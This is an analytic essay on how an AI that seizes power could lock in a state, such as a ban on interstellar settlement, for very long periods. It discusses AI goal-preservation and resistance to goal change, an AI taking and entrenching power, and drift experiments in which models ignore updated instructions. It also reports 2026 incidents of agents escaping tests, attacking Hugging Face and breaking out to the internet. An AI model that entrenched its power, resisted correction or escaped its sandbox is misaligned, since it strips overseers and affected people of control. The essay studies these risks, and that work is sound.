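A stopping condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. If the chance of war within the solar system is 0.1% each year, independent of what happened before, it will take about 1,700 years on average to get a thousand peaceful years in a row. If the chance is 1% each year, it will take about 2.3 million years on average. The people who wrote the condition may have thought of the ban as temporary, but in the second case it would almost certainly outlast anyone they could expect to know.

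The condition also needs a judge other than the AI, which could otherwise count every brawl as a war and restart the thousand years. Whoever writes the condition should also specify what the AI does after it stops, because an AI with no further goal might leave its patrols running unattended.

A goal can include a procedure for revising values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill counts values that include such a procedure as values that can persist. An AI that always wants "whatever the inhabitants would choose after a century of debate" might enforce a ban in one century and pay for starships in the next. Its values have changed if "values" means the latest result of the procedure, but not if it means the procedure itself.

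### When the state outlasts the goal

A state may also continue after the AI has stopped wanting it. If the AI's goals change after 30,000 years and it lifts the ban on leaving the solar system, people may still stay for several more centuries while they relearn how to build starships. The state "nobody lives beyond the solar system" would then outlast the state "nobody may leave", which ended when the AI lifted the ban.

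The way people divide resources can have a similar effect if whoever settles a star system can hold it indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that people might claim whichever systems they reach first, which would favour whoever was strongest at the time. Alternatively, he suggests, they might hold an auction, which would favour the rich. Owners could later trade systems or give them away, but the final division would depend heavily on the first. The people who chose the auction might regret it but be unable to persuade the winners to give anything back.

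Distance could also put a state beyond the reach of the agent that created it. Sandberg and colleagues point out that decisions made before colonists leave could remain in force even after the colonies lose contact with one another. The expansion of the universe will isolate a typical cluster of galaxies from the others in about 120 billion years. If an AI has sent machines to another cluster to enforce a rule, and changes its mind after the clusters are isolated, it can't tell the machines to stop. The state has then outlasted the AI's goal of maintaining it, though the machines may still have that goal.

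A new goal can also give the AI a new reason to keep an old state. If it stops caring about peace and becomes interested only in astronomy, it might keep the ban so that no colony can interfere with its telescopes. Many goals give an agent some reason to keep its power and resources, so measures that protect these are more likely than most to survive a change of goals. But an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it, as Thorstad's distinctions suggest. For example, an AI that had come to care mainly about people's freedom might give up the ban even if that left its telescopes less safe.

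Goals and states can therefore change together or separately:

| | The ban stays | The ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| The goal stays the same | The AI wants peace, and the yearly chance of war levels off at 0.6%. | The AI wants peace, and the yearly chance of war falls below 0.5% in year 14. |
| The goal changes | The AI loses interest in peace but keeps the ban to protect its telescopes. | The AI comes to care more about freedom than peace and lifts the ban in year 3. |

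If the ban ended in year 14, that would be only modest evidence that the AI still wanted peace, unless the observer had predicted that date from the AI's goal.

### What a fixed goal fixes

If the AI's goal never changes, its policy might not change either. In the example with known risks, the AI follows the rule "Keep the ban in any year when the chance of war without it is above 0.5%" in both year 13 and year 14, and acts differently only because its situation has changed. But the policy stays the same only if the AI's way of reasoning does too. The AI that thought of the electrodes had the same goal as before but a new idea for achieving it, and anyone writing down its policy a year earlier would have left them out. A goal also doesn't determine which of two actions the AI will choose when both serve it equally well.

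The final outcome can be fixed even when the route to it is not. In the problems covered by Trélat and Zuazua's theorem, the best plan over a long period approaches the same steady state wherever it starts. Someone who knew the AI's goal could then predict what state the world would be in most of the time, without knowing its current state.

That isn't true of every problem. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) examines cases where different starting points can lead to different steady states under the same objective, and where no single steady state may attract all the best plans. The ban could work like this too. If the AI takes power before anyone has left the solar system, it may keep everyone there to prevent a war. If ten thousand colonies already exist, ordering their people home might start the war it wants to avoid, so it leaves them alone.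 Two AIs with identical goals could then maintain opposite states forever because one was built a few centuries after the other.

In other cases, a fixed goal only limits the range of possible histories. Suppose that once a century someone invents a new weapon, which raises the chance of war to 2%, and that the chance then falls by a tenth each year as before. The AI bans settlement for the first fourteen years of each century and allows it for the remaining eighty-six. Neither policy is permanent, but an observer could predict the whole pattern. Like MacAskill's example of a society stuck in boom and bust, this society is confined to a narrow range of changing paths. A person who wanted to leave would care much more about whether settlement was currently allowed than about the overall pattern.

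### When locked-in values predict the state

Whether a fixed goal tells us much about the ban depends largely on whether the AI wants the ban itself or only something the ban helps it get. Suppose we are 99% sure that the AI's goal will stay the same for a million years, and that the ban has a 50% chance of lasting that long if the goal changes. If the AI wants peace, and there is a 10% chance that colonies will remain dangerous enough to justify the ban, then

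*P*(ban lasts) = 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.50 ≈ 10%

If the AI instead wants the ban for its own sake, and the ban therefore has a 95% chance of lasting as long as the goal does, the same calculation gives about 95%. We are equally sure of the AI's values in both cases.

In the original example, the AI will keep the ban forever only if it values the ban for its own sake, apart from any effect on peace, at 5 units a year or more, since the ban does 5 units of harm a year. A smaller value only delays the end of the ban. If the value is 4 units a year, the AI keeps the ban as long as the expected harm from war plus 4 is more than 5, which moves the end from year 14 to year 29. A value of 4.9 units moves it to year 51.

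Even that result holds only if the harm stays the same. If the number of people who want to leave grows by 1% a year, and the harm grows with it, an AI that values the ban at 20 units a year will lift it in year 140. An AI that ranks the ban above everything else would never lift it, however great the harm became.

A state that is only a means to a goal can be just as predictable if the reason for it is permanent. Perhaps a hostile colony could never be dislodged once it had settled another star, and some fact about human nature keeps the chance of war above 0.5% forever. A peace-seeking AI would then keep the ban for as long as it wanted peace. To predict this, we would need to know about human nature and the defence of star systems as well as the AI's goal.

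Even if an AI's final goal is a ban on settling beyond the solar system, only the ban is predictable. The AI could achieve that goal with a trillion contented people living around the Sun, or by leaving no one alive.

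## Whether an AI's goals would stay the same

An AI that could lift its ban on interstellar settlement but doesn't want to might later change its mind. It might change its goals on purpose, or they might change without anyone intending it, which is called goal drift.

Drift wouldn't necessarily help the people who want to leave. In the earlier example, an AI that banned settlement only to keep the peace would lift the ban in year 14, once the danger had faded. If its goals had drifted by year 10 so that it wanted the ban for its own sake, it would keep the ban even after the danger had faded.

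### Why an agent would protect its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different aims would tend to protect those aims, and Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. *Instrumental succession*, an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, explains that Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency, without implying feelings. Some critics still found the word too human, and Bostrom wrote of "instrumental values" instead.

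According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it makes sure its future versions pursue them too. Suppose the peace-seeking AI could rewrite itself to care only about astronomy. It expects a 99% chance of a peaceful century if it stays as it is and a 60% chance if it rewrites itself. Because its current goal is peace, it compares the two futures only by how peaceful they are, and gives no weight to how satisfied the rewritten AI would be with its astronomy. It therefore chooses not to rewrite itself.

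*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues that an agent will never choose an action that would alter its utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) if it cares only about maximising that function and can predict the alteration. "Never" is a little too strong, since an agent might accept new goals if somebody would otherwise switch it off. The argument also doesn't cover changes that the agent fails to foresee.

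It is also unclear how many goals the argument applies to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are picked at random, and found that rational choice is still biased towards preserving those desires, though not guaranteed to preserve them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats goal protection as a tendency that is present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it, so a designer might be able to build an AI without it.

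### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) says that someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Instrumental rationality doesn't include choosing good ends. Omohundro and Bostrom meant their claim to hold whatever an agent's ends are, so they can appeal only to instrumental rationality to support it.

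In one of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday. The AI could likewise abandon the goal of keeping its ban on Monday and lift the ban on Tuesday, without ever being bad at pursuing the goals it had at the time.

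This resembles the older "wide-scope" view of what rationality demands of someone who has an end but doesn't intend the means she thinks necessary. On that view, she can resolve the conflict by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up her belief that the means are necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* reports an objection to treating these options alike. Dropping an end because it has become inconvenient does seem a poor way to respect it.

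Southan posted the paper on LessWrong, under the title *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, and most of the replies raised what the paper calls the delay objection. In one critic's version of another of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep the goal to get one.

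The paper answers that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later, but not when the means you give up is the goal itself. By the time Marian leaves the wall unpainted, a blue wall is no longer her goal. The critic replies that irrationality lies in failing to take the necessary means, whether or not the failure to achieve the goal comes later.

The critic seems right about an agent that judges the whole future by what it wants now. The disagreement is about whether every agent with a goal has to do that. Another commenter contrasted two rules an AI might follow:

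maximise E[*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + …]

maximise E[*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + …]

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states of the world in later years. Under the first rule, the AI scores every year by its present values, *V*₀. Under the second, it scores each year by the values it will hold that year.

Suppose the AI is planning for 100 years, and keeping its goal of peace would earn 9 points out of 10 each year. It could instead rewrite itself to be content with anything. Each year would then be worth 4 points by its present values but 10 by its new ones. Under the first rule, which uses its present values, it compares 900 with 400 and keeps its goal. Under the second, which uses its new values for the years after the rewrite, it compares 900 with 1,000 and rewrites itself at once. The commenter found the second kind of agent strange, and added that no attempt so far to describe an AI that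 is indifferent to having its goals changed has been satisfying.

Southan claims only that an agent that gave up its goal would not have made a mistake about means. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. He doesn't think his argument depends on the second rule, because he isn't predicting that an AI will abandon its goals.

The commenter also suggested that AIs might have preferences of the first kind anyway, because people roughly do, current AIs seem to a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan called this plausible but noted that it rests on assumptions about what an AI will be like, while Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a completely alien one.

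That concession matters more for the ban than the dispute about rationality does. The timing problem is a reason to doubt that every advanced AI would protect its goals, but a permanent ban needs only one AI that does. Someone who wants the ban can build that AI to follow the first rule or to value staying the same for its own sake. The AI would then try to keep its goals, and the remaining question is whether it could succeed.

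### Five safeguards against drift

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes methods by which an institution run by AIs might keep its values even if individual AIs sometimes changed theirs. The methods build on one another.

The institution first needs an accurate record of its original values, which may be a complete copy of the original AI. The storage scheme described earlier could preserve this record, but it doesn't prevent the values of the working AIs from changing as they continue to learn after the copy is made.

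The institution can therefore often reset its AIs to versions that have passed thorough tests. A program that flies a patrol craft, for example, doesn't need to remember the last century. Drift can then build up only between resets. Some jobs, such as negotiating with the inhabitants for decades, need a longer memory. The institution can have other AIs with less experience of the job supervise the negotiator and keep re-testing it. The supervisors may not understand everything it does, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic, especially if they had tools for reading its thoughts.

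For important or unfamiliar questions, the institution can consult a restored original. Somebody has to tell the original what has happened in the meantime, and asking it about everything would be slow. The institution could instead give its working AIs the goal of doing whatever this longer process would recommend, and test them heavily on the situations they meet most often.

Majority votes deal with drift that is effectively random. Suppose nine AIs with slightly different backgrounds each have an independent 5% chance of judging a question wrongly. The chance that a majority gets it wrong is about 1 in 30,000. But if there is a 1% chance that the same argument would mislead all nine, the vote will go wrong at least 1% of the time, and adding voters won't help.

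The last method is to avoid whatever might shift the AIs' values. Forethought lists some warning signs. An AI might endorse something that less informed versions of itself strongly reject, have disagreements it can't resolve with AIs that have had different experiences, or show doubts about the founding principles when others inspect its thoughts. The institution could usually find the cause and change the design. If it couldn't, it could keep its AIs away from the inputs that caused the problem and settle the question in a safe but second-rate way. Taking this avoidance further could mean halting all technological and social progress. An institution that stopped too early might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

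Finnveden and his coauthors think it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Their claim is about what is feasible with enough effort, and it leaves a good deal of room for failure.

### What the safeguards might miss

The paper itself raises a doubt about whether an AI's values could stay fixed as it keeps learning. This might be possible if a designer could store its goals separately from the rest of its mind, for example as an explicit utility function. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and to change as we learn. If advanced AI is similar, it may be impossible to keep teaching it about the world without changing its values. For example, an AI that learns more about what war is like may come to mean something different by "peace".

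An argument could also lead the AI to violate its goal while believing it was following it. The earlier case of the utilitarian civilisation that filled the world with the wrong thing is an example. Under the ban, the AI might accept an argument that digital people aren't really people, and let a trillion of them leave for other stars. The stored goal would still read "no people may settle beyond the solar system", and the AI would sincerely report that it had kept to it.

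If a restored original AI objected, the institution would have to decide whether its working AI had made an error or had learned something the original didn't know. If the institution always sides with the original, it can never correct the founders' mistakes. If it sides with whichever AI has the better argument, it is relying on the kind of reasoning it was trying to check.

Finnveden and his coauthors also allow that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused some kinds of inquiry could keep arbitrary values. An AI with a bad reason for its ban could then keep the ban forever only by avoiding the thoughts that would show the reason was bad.

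Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering and the far future, doubts that goal preservation would work in complex systems. The safeguards give some support to that doubt because each adds machinery. Some part of the system has to decide when a question is important enough for the original, choose what to tell it, count the votes and carry out the resets. If the part that chooses the questions drifts, the original may never receive an important one. The institution can add supervisors for that part, but they will need supervising too. Preservation may still be possible, since engineers do build dependable systems out of undependable parts. But accurate copying settles only a small part of whether an AI's goals would stay the same.

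### Competition among values

Competition of the kind Hanson described can also change which values are in charge, without any agent changing its mind.

This could happen inside the institution that enforces the ban. Suppose one in a million of the AI's working copies has drifted towards making extra copies of itself, and this kind grows 0.1% a year faster than the rest. It would make up half of all copies after about 13,800 years. If the AI resets every copy once a year, the drifted kind gains only 0.1% on the others before it disappears. But competition would favour any drifted copies that also escaped the resets, because they would keep growing in number.

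Finnveden and colleagues think competition among values might largely disappear if AIs were equally good at pursuing instrumental goals, whatever their final goals. An AI that wants peace and an AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible would both start by building factories and defences, so neither would have an advantage.

Saving resources until the competition ends works only for values that can wait. An AI that spends a tenth of its output each year on making the inhabitants comfortable will grow more slowly than a rival that spends nothing on them. If it saved everything until the competition was over, the people alive today would get nothing. Values that require helping someone now are therefore at a disadvantage until the competition ends.

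The AI in the running example can hold such values because it has no rivals. The ban helps prevent rivals from emerging, since colonies beyond the AI's reach could develop and spread values that it couldn't reset.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers can't test an AI for a million years, but they have measured how well language models keep to an assigned goal over a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the simulation offered stocks that served one aim or the other. Each step of the simulation represented a quarter of a year. In some runs, news stories and emails pressed the model for 30 steps to pursue the other aim, without directly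 telling it to change its goal.

The main drift score measures how far the share of the available budget that the model puts into the right stocks falls under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Instructions that insisted on the goal and told the model to ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift.

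With the profit goal and the plainer instructions, the two more capable models drifted further than the other two. They may have been acting on a preference for lower emissions from training. Arike and colleagues say it is unclear whether such preferences or differences between the messages explain why drift was stronger toward lower emissions. So a model could score as having drifted from its assigned goal because its deeper values stayed the same.

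Other runs tested whether an agent would start to treat a means as an end, a change that would matter a great deal for the ban. The model first had to pursue profits temporarily, as a means of cutting emissions, for up to 64 steps. It then had ten steps to return to its real goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Across the models, failing to undo earlier choices was a bigger problem than making new bad ones. An AI with the same weakness might stop building patrol craft once the danger had passed but leave the existing ones flying.

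To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then filled the temporary phase with a single repeated token (a short unit of text). This produced much less drift in nearly every case, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier answers with random strings, the model increasingly copied those strings. They concluded that models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their own record, but called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

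In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, running each experiment ten times. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason before answering kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal over the next ten steps. When the record also included a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift within ten steps.

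This is a problem for the plan to consult a restored original. The original hasn't drifted, but it has to read records written by its successors to learn what has happened since it went into storage. If it reads thousands of pages in which they pursue the wrong goal, it may start pursuing that goal too. Forethought's suggestion to brief several copies in different ways would help only if at least some of the briefings left those records out.

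In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the models' standing instructions after 15 steps, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. This counted as "drift", which in these experiments means departing from the current instructions, even though the models' behaviour had not changed. An AI like that might continue a ban after the people entitled to end it had done so.

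Menon and colleagues also found that a drifted record affected the models differently in a simulated emergency room than in the stock-trading test. In the emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of sicker ones. The researchers ran each of those experiments only five times.

### A lock-in phase in training

Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, suggest that AI systems may become harder to change as they approach general intelligence. They compare today's models to children who imitate everyone, and expect later systems to go through something like adolescence and settle into an identity. They give four signs that this has happened:

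1. The model behaves the same way when someone rewords a request, assigns it a different role or makes a mild attempt to trick it.
2. The internal features it relies on stay largely the same through small amounts of further training.
3. If it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, it chooses them more consistently.
4. Reversing its main refusals and approvals takes large changes to the model or makes it less capable.

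The experiments were small. Amaral and Aschheim trained four models with between about 1 and 8 billion parameters to behave like a "cautious scientist", and examined between 5 and 19 saved versions of each. They measured how closely the model's internal activity matched that character, and how consistently it refused requests under different attempts to steer it. If *p* is the chance of refusal under one attempt and *p̄* is the average over all of them, the consistency score is

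1 − 2 × the average of |*p* − *p̄*|

A model scores 0 if it always refuses under one half of the attempts and never refuses under the other half. It scores 1 if it never refuses anything, so a high score doesn't mean that a model has firm principles.

In Gemma 2B, consistency rose from about 47% to about 64% within 20 training steps but had fallen most of the way back by step 75, which fits poorly with lock-in. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from about 17% to more than 80%, but the model was also adding more disclaimers to its answers, which may explain part of the rise. None of the four models was a mixture-of-experts model, so the third sign could not appear. Amaral and Aschheim propose a test of the fourth sign but don't report one. The results show that a little training can quickly change how a small model behaves, but not that the change would be hard to undo.

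### From thirty steps to a million years

The 30 steps of the stock-trading test represent seven and a half years of investing, but the models completed them in a record of at most roughly 100,000 tokens. The models were following a written instruction and received no further training during the test. The AI in the running example would have its own goals and keep learning for a million years. Arike and colleagues caution that they studied only goals given in a prompt, and that goals a model acquires in training might behave differently.

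A perfect record on short tasks is weak evidence of how an AI would behave over long ones. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 1.25% chance of buying the wrong stocks in each run, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no wrong purchases in 240 runs. An AI that took the same risk once a year would have only about a 2% chance of going three centuries without a failure.

The failures in these tests are also weak evidence against the possibility of very stable AI. The models had none of the safeguards that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, and the newer models resisted pressure that the older ones did not. An engineer who wanted to build a permanent ban could reasonably hope that later models would do even better.

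Short tests are more informative about an AI that relies on resets. If the institution restores every working AI to a tested version each New Year, each one has to stay faithful for only a year, and engineers can study a year's drift directly. They could also test whether an original recovers after reading a corrupted record, or how often nine copies make the same mistake. These tests couldn't rule out a rare argument that every copy would accept. Such an argument might never come up in testing, but a single occurrence in a million years would be enough to change the AI's goals.

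## How a temporary arrangement can become permanent

A ban on interstellar settlement might last a million years even if it was first imposed for only ten. Suppose the AI has just taken power, other powers could still defeat it, and it expects to hold on for about ten years. It bans settlement for only that long. If it spends those years building monitors and patrol craft, it may be able to stay in power for another twenty and extend the ban, then repeat the process.

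A government could hold power indefinitely without ever having to secure more than the next period, if it uses each period to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he imagines leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, and they use the 20 years to secure 40.

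A group could also deepen its control over time, at first only making sure that it stays in power and later fixing particular laws or values. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have done something like this without planning it. Their constitution has helped some liberal values survive for 250 years in a modified form. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, those values might last for an extremely long time. He concludes that a society could pass a "point of no return" well before anyone has the technology to keep a state going forever.

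### Doubling from ten years

After *n* doubling periods, a regime has lasted 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. That is 655,350 years after 16 periods and 1,310,710 after 17, so the regime passes a million years during the 17th.

If the regime has a 10% risk of falling in each period, however long the period is, its chance of surviving all 17 is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. If every period lasted only ten years, it would have to survive 100,000 of them, and its chance would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁶.

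A constant 10% risk of falling in each period is already a generous assumption for the regime, because the periods keep getting longer. The yearly risk has to drop from about 1% in the first decade to about one in six million in the seventeenth period. Even under this assumption, the regime is certain to fall eventually.

If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance of never falling is

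0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%

A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its risks of ending in each period add up to a finite total. Here they add up to 20%, while a constant risk of 10% per period would add up to infinity.

| Periods survived | Years | Chance if the risk stays at 10% | Chance if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
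| 17 | 1,310,710 | 17% | 81% |
| All | Forever | 0% | 81% |

If a regime's risk of falling keeps halving, most of the danger to it comes early. When it takes power, it has about a 19% chance of ever falling. That drops to about 5% if it survives thirty years, and to less than 1% if it survives 310. Its opponents therefore have their best chance while it still looks temporary. The chance of stopping it keeps shrinking, so no particular date is the point of no return.

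### Where the argument could break

A regime has to keep finding ways to make its next period more secure, whereas a rocket that reaches escape velocity can switch off its engine and coast. If the AI can never secure more than 160 years at a time, and has a 10% risk of falling in each period, its chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10²⁸⁶. The argument therefore depends on whether technology keeps offering new protection until the regime is almost perfectly safe.

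MacAskill has better evidence that rulers will try to entrench themselves than that they will succeed. One of his examples is Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and made attendance at Catholic Mass compulsory. Within a few years, Elizabeth I had banned the Mass and was putting Catholics to death. Mary clearly wanted to make England permanently Catholic, but she couldn't control what her successor did. MacAskill thinks advanced AI would remove this obstacle. That is plausible, but no ruler has yet shown that it can be done.

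The ruler also has to want each extension. MacAskill thinks most rulers would, since power helps them protect whatever they value, and giving it up might let in a regime they consider terrible. But even a small chance of stepping down adds up if it never shrinks. Suppose the risk of overthrow halves each period, as before, but the AI also has a constant 5% chance per period of stepping down. Its chance of holding power for 17 periods falls from 81% to about 34%, and it is certain to lose power eventually. To hold power forever, the AI would have to become steadily less likely to step down as well as harder to overthrow.

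### Pauses that people can renew

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the same idea to something MacAskill would like to see. By "viatopia" he means a society on track to reach some near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. As AI progress speeds up, the leading country might pause work on the most advanced AI systems for one month. By the end of the month, its decision-makers might see that they need another, and later a few more.

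MacAskill thinks people are much more likely to agree to a one-month pause than to one lasting decades, and that the leading country could plausibly pause for a month on its own without losing its lead. The people deciding on each extension would know more than anyone does now and have better AI advice. He proposes something similar for a world constitutional convention. The delegates would have a month to write a constitution, but they could adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate. The whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people wanted to do all the thinking themselves.

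The length of each extension strongly affects how long such a pause would last. If decision-makers have a 90% chance of renewing a one-month pause for another month each time, the pause has about a 1 in 280,000 chance of lasting ten years, because they have to renew it 119 times. If each extension is instead twice as long as the period before it, they need only six renewals, and the chance is about 53%.

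Renewing the pause may get harder as the country's lead shrinks. If a rival is three months behind, a one-month pause leaves the country ahead, but a fourth month would let the rival overtake it. A long pause would therefore probably need an agreement with the rival, even if the first month didn't.

The mechanism doesn't ensure that people renew an arrangement for good reasons. Delegates who gained power under a one-year constitution might renew it to keep that power. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection will show decision-makers that they need more, but it might also convince them, wrongly, that they have reflected enough.

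### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, and neither pause lasted long. In July, agents running on its models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. That pause had already ended, but the company was still delaying its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

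OpenAI gave no timetable for restarting the work it had suspended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. It restarted the large run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that new safety and security requirements were in place by then and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security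 concerns*.

These pauses were shorter than the month MacAskill proposes, and they had a different purpose. Decision-makers would use his month to think about what to do next, and might find they need longer. OpenAI was mainly trying to make its existing plans safe enough to continue, so it had little reason to extend the pause once it judged that its safeguards were ready.

OpenAI also had competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

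The two episodes are weak evidence against MacAskill's proposal, in which a government deliberately makes time to reflect. But they show that a short pause doesn't necessarily lead to a longer one, even when a new incident follows within weeks.

Some of the safety measures outlasted the pauses. In August, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for programs that run code written by its models. It also expanded its monitoring, using computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors. But the company wrote these rules and could repeal them, just as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

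OpenAI also judged for itself when it was ready to resume training. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

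### Ending by default or continuing by default

An arrangement can be set up to end unless somebody renews it, or to continue unless somebody stops it. The difference matters most when the people in charge might not reach a decision.

Suppose a council decides every ten years whether to keep a ban. Each time, there is a 60% chance that it agrees to keep the ban, a 10% chance that it agrees to end it, and a 30% chance that it can't agree. If the ban continues when the council can't agree, it has a 90% chance of surviving each meeting and about a 35% chance of surviving ten. If the ban ends when the council can't agree, those chances fall to 60% and about 0.6%, even though the council's preferences are the same.

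A single AI that always reaches a decision would get the same result whether the patrols stop or continue by default, but the default would matter if the AI broke down. If the patrols stop unless the AI sends a new order every year, people are free to leave within a year of its failure. If the patrols continue until the AI recalls them, they may go on turning ships back for as long as their machinery works.

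An expiry date doesn't guarantee that an arrangement will be short. Britain's income tax expires each year unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament has kept renewing it since 1842. But a pause that continues by default can be brief if the people who control it want it to end, as happened with OpenAI's hold on its largest run.

Anyone designing a temporary arrangement needs to specify what happens if nobody agrees on a replacement. Suppose MacAskill's one-year constitution reaches the end of its year while the delegates are still arguing. If it stays in force, whoever benefits from it has a reason to prolong the argument. If it lapses, the world might have no settled law for AI or space, and the strongest countries could do as they liked.

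OpenAI's August rules made stopping the default on a much smaller scale. If its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The AI's work then stays paused unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue.

An expiry date protects people less if the arrangement influences how they vote on renewing it. After a century under a ban on colonies, for example, people might renew it because they have heard all their lives that colonies are dangerous.

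### When nobody chooses the lock-in

People and language models could entrench a belief by influencing each other, without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could happen. The models learn from what people write and prefer, and people learn from the models. Each side treats the other as an independent source, so both can mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them, for new evidence.

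In the mathematical version, a group tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the yearly chance of war with distant colonies. Each member keeps making new measurements, which contain random errors but are right on average. In each round, each member combines all their own measurements so far with the latest estimates of the people or AIs they trust.

The *trust matrix* *W* records how much weight each member gives to every other member's stated confidence. A weight of 1 means accepting it in full, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its claimed precision. The members' confidence then follows the rule

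*q*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ₊₁ + *Wq*ₜ

Here *p* is the precision each member gets from its own measurements, and *q* is its total precision after it also uses information from the others. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher number means more confidence.

The long-run outcome depends on the *spectral radius* of the trust matrix, ρ(*W*), which is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues. It is roughly the factor by which old confidence grows each round as it circulates through the group. If ρ(*W*) is less than 1, old confidence fades, new measurements correct the mistakes, and every member's combined estimate reaches the truth with probability 1. If ρ(*W*) is greater than 1, old confidence keeps growing, and at least one member has zero probability of reaching the truth. The printed theorem uses the symbol for a member's private average, but that average would reach the truth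 anyway, so the result must be about the combined estimate.

For one AI and *N* − 1 users who talk only to the AI, the condition for settled false belief becomes

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. When this holds, every member fails to settle on the truth.

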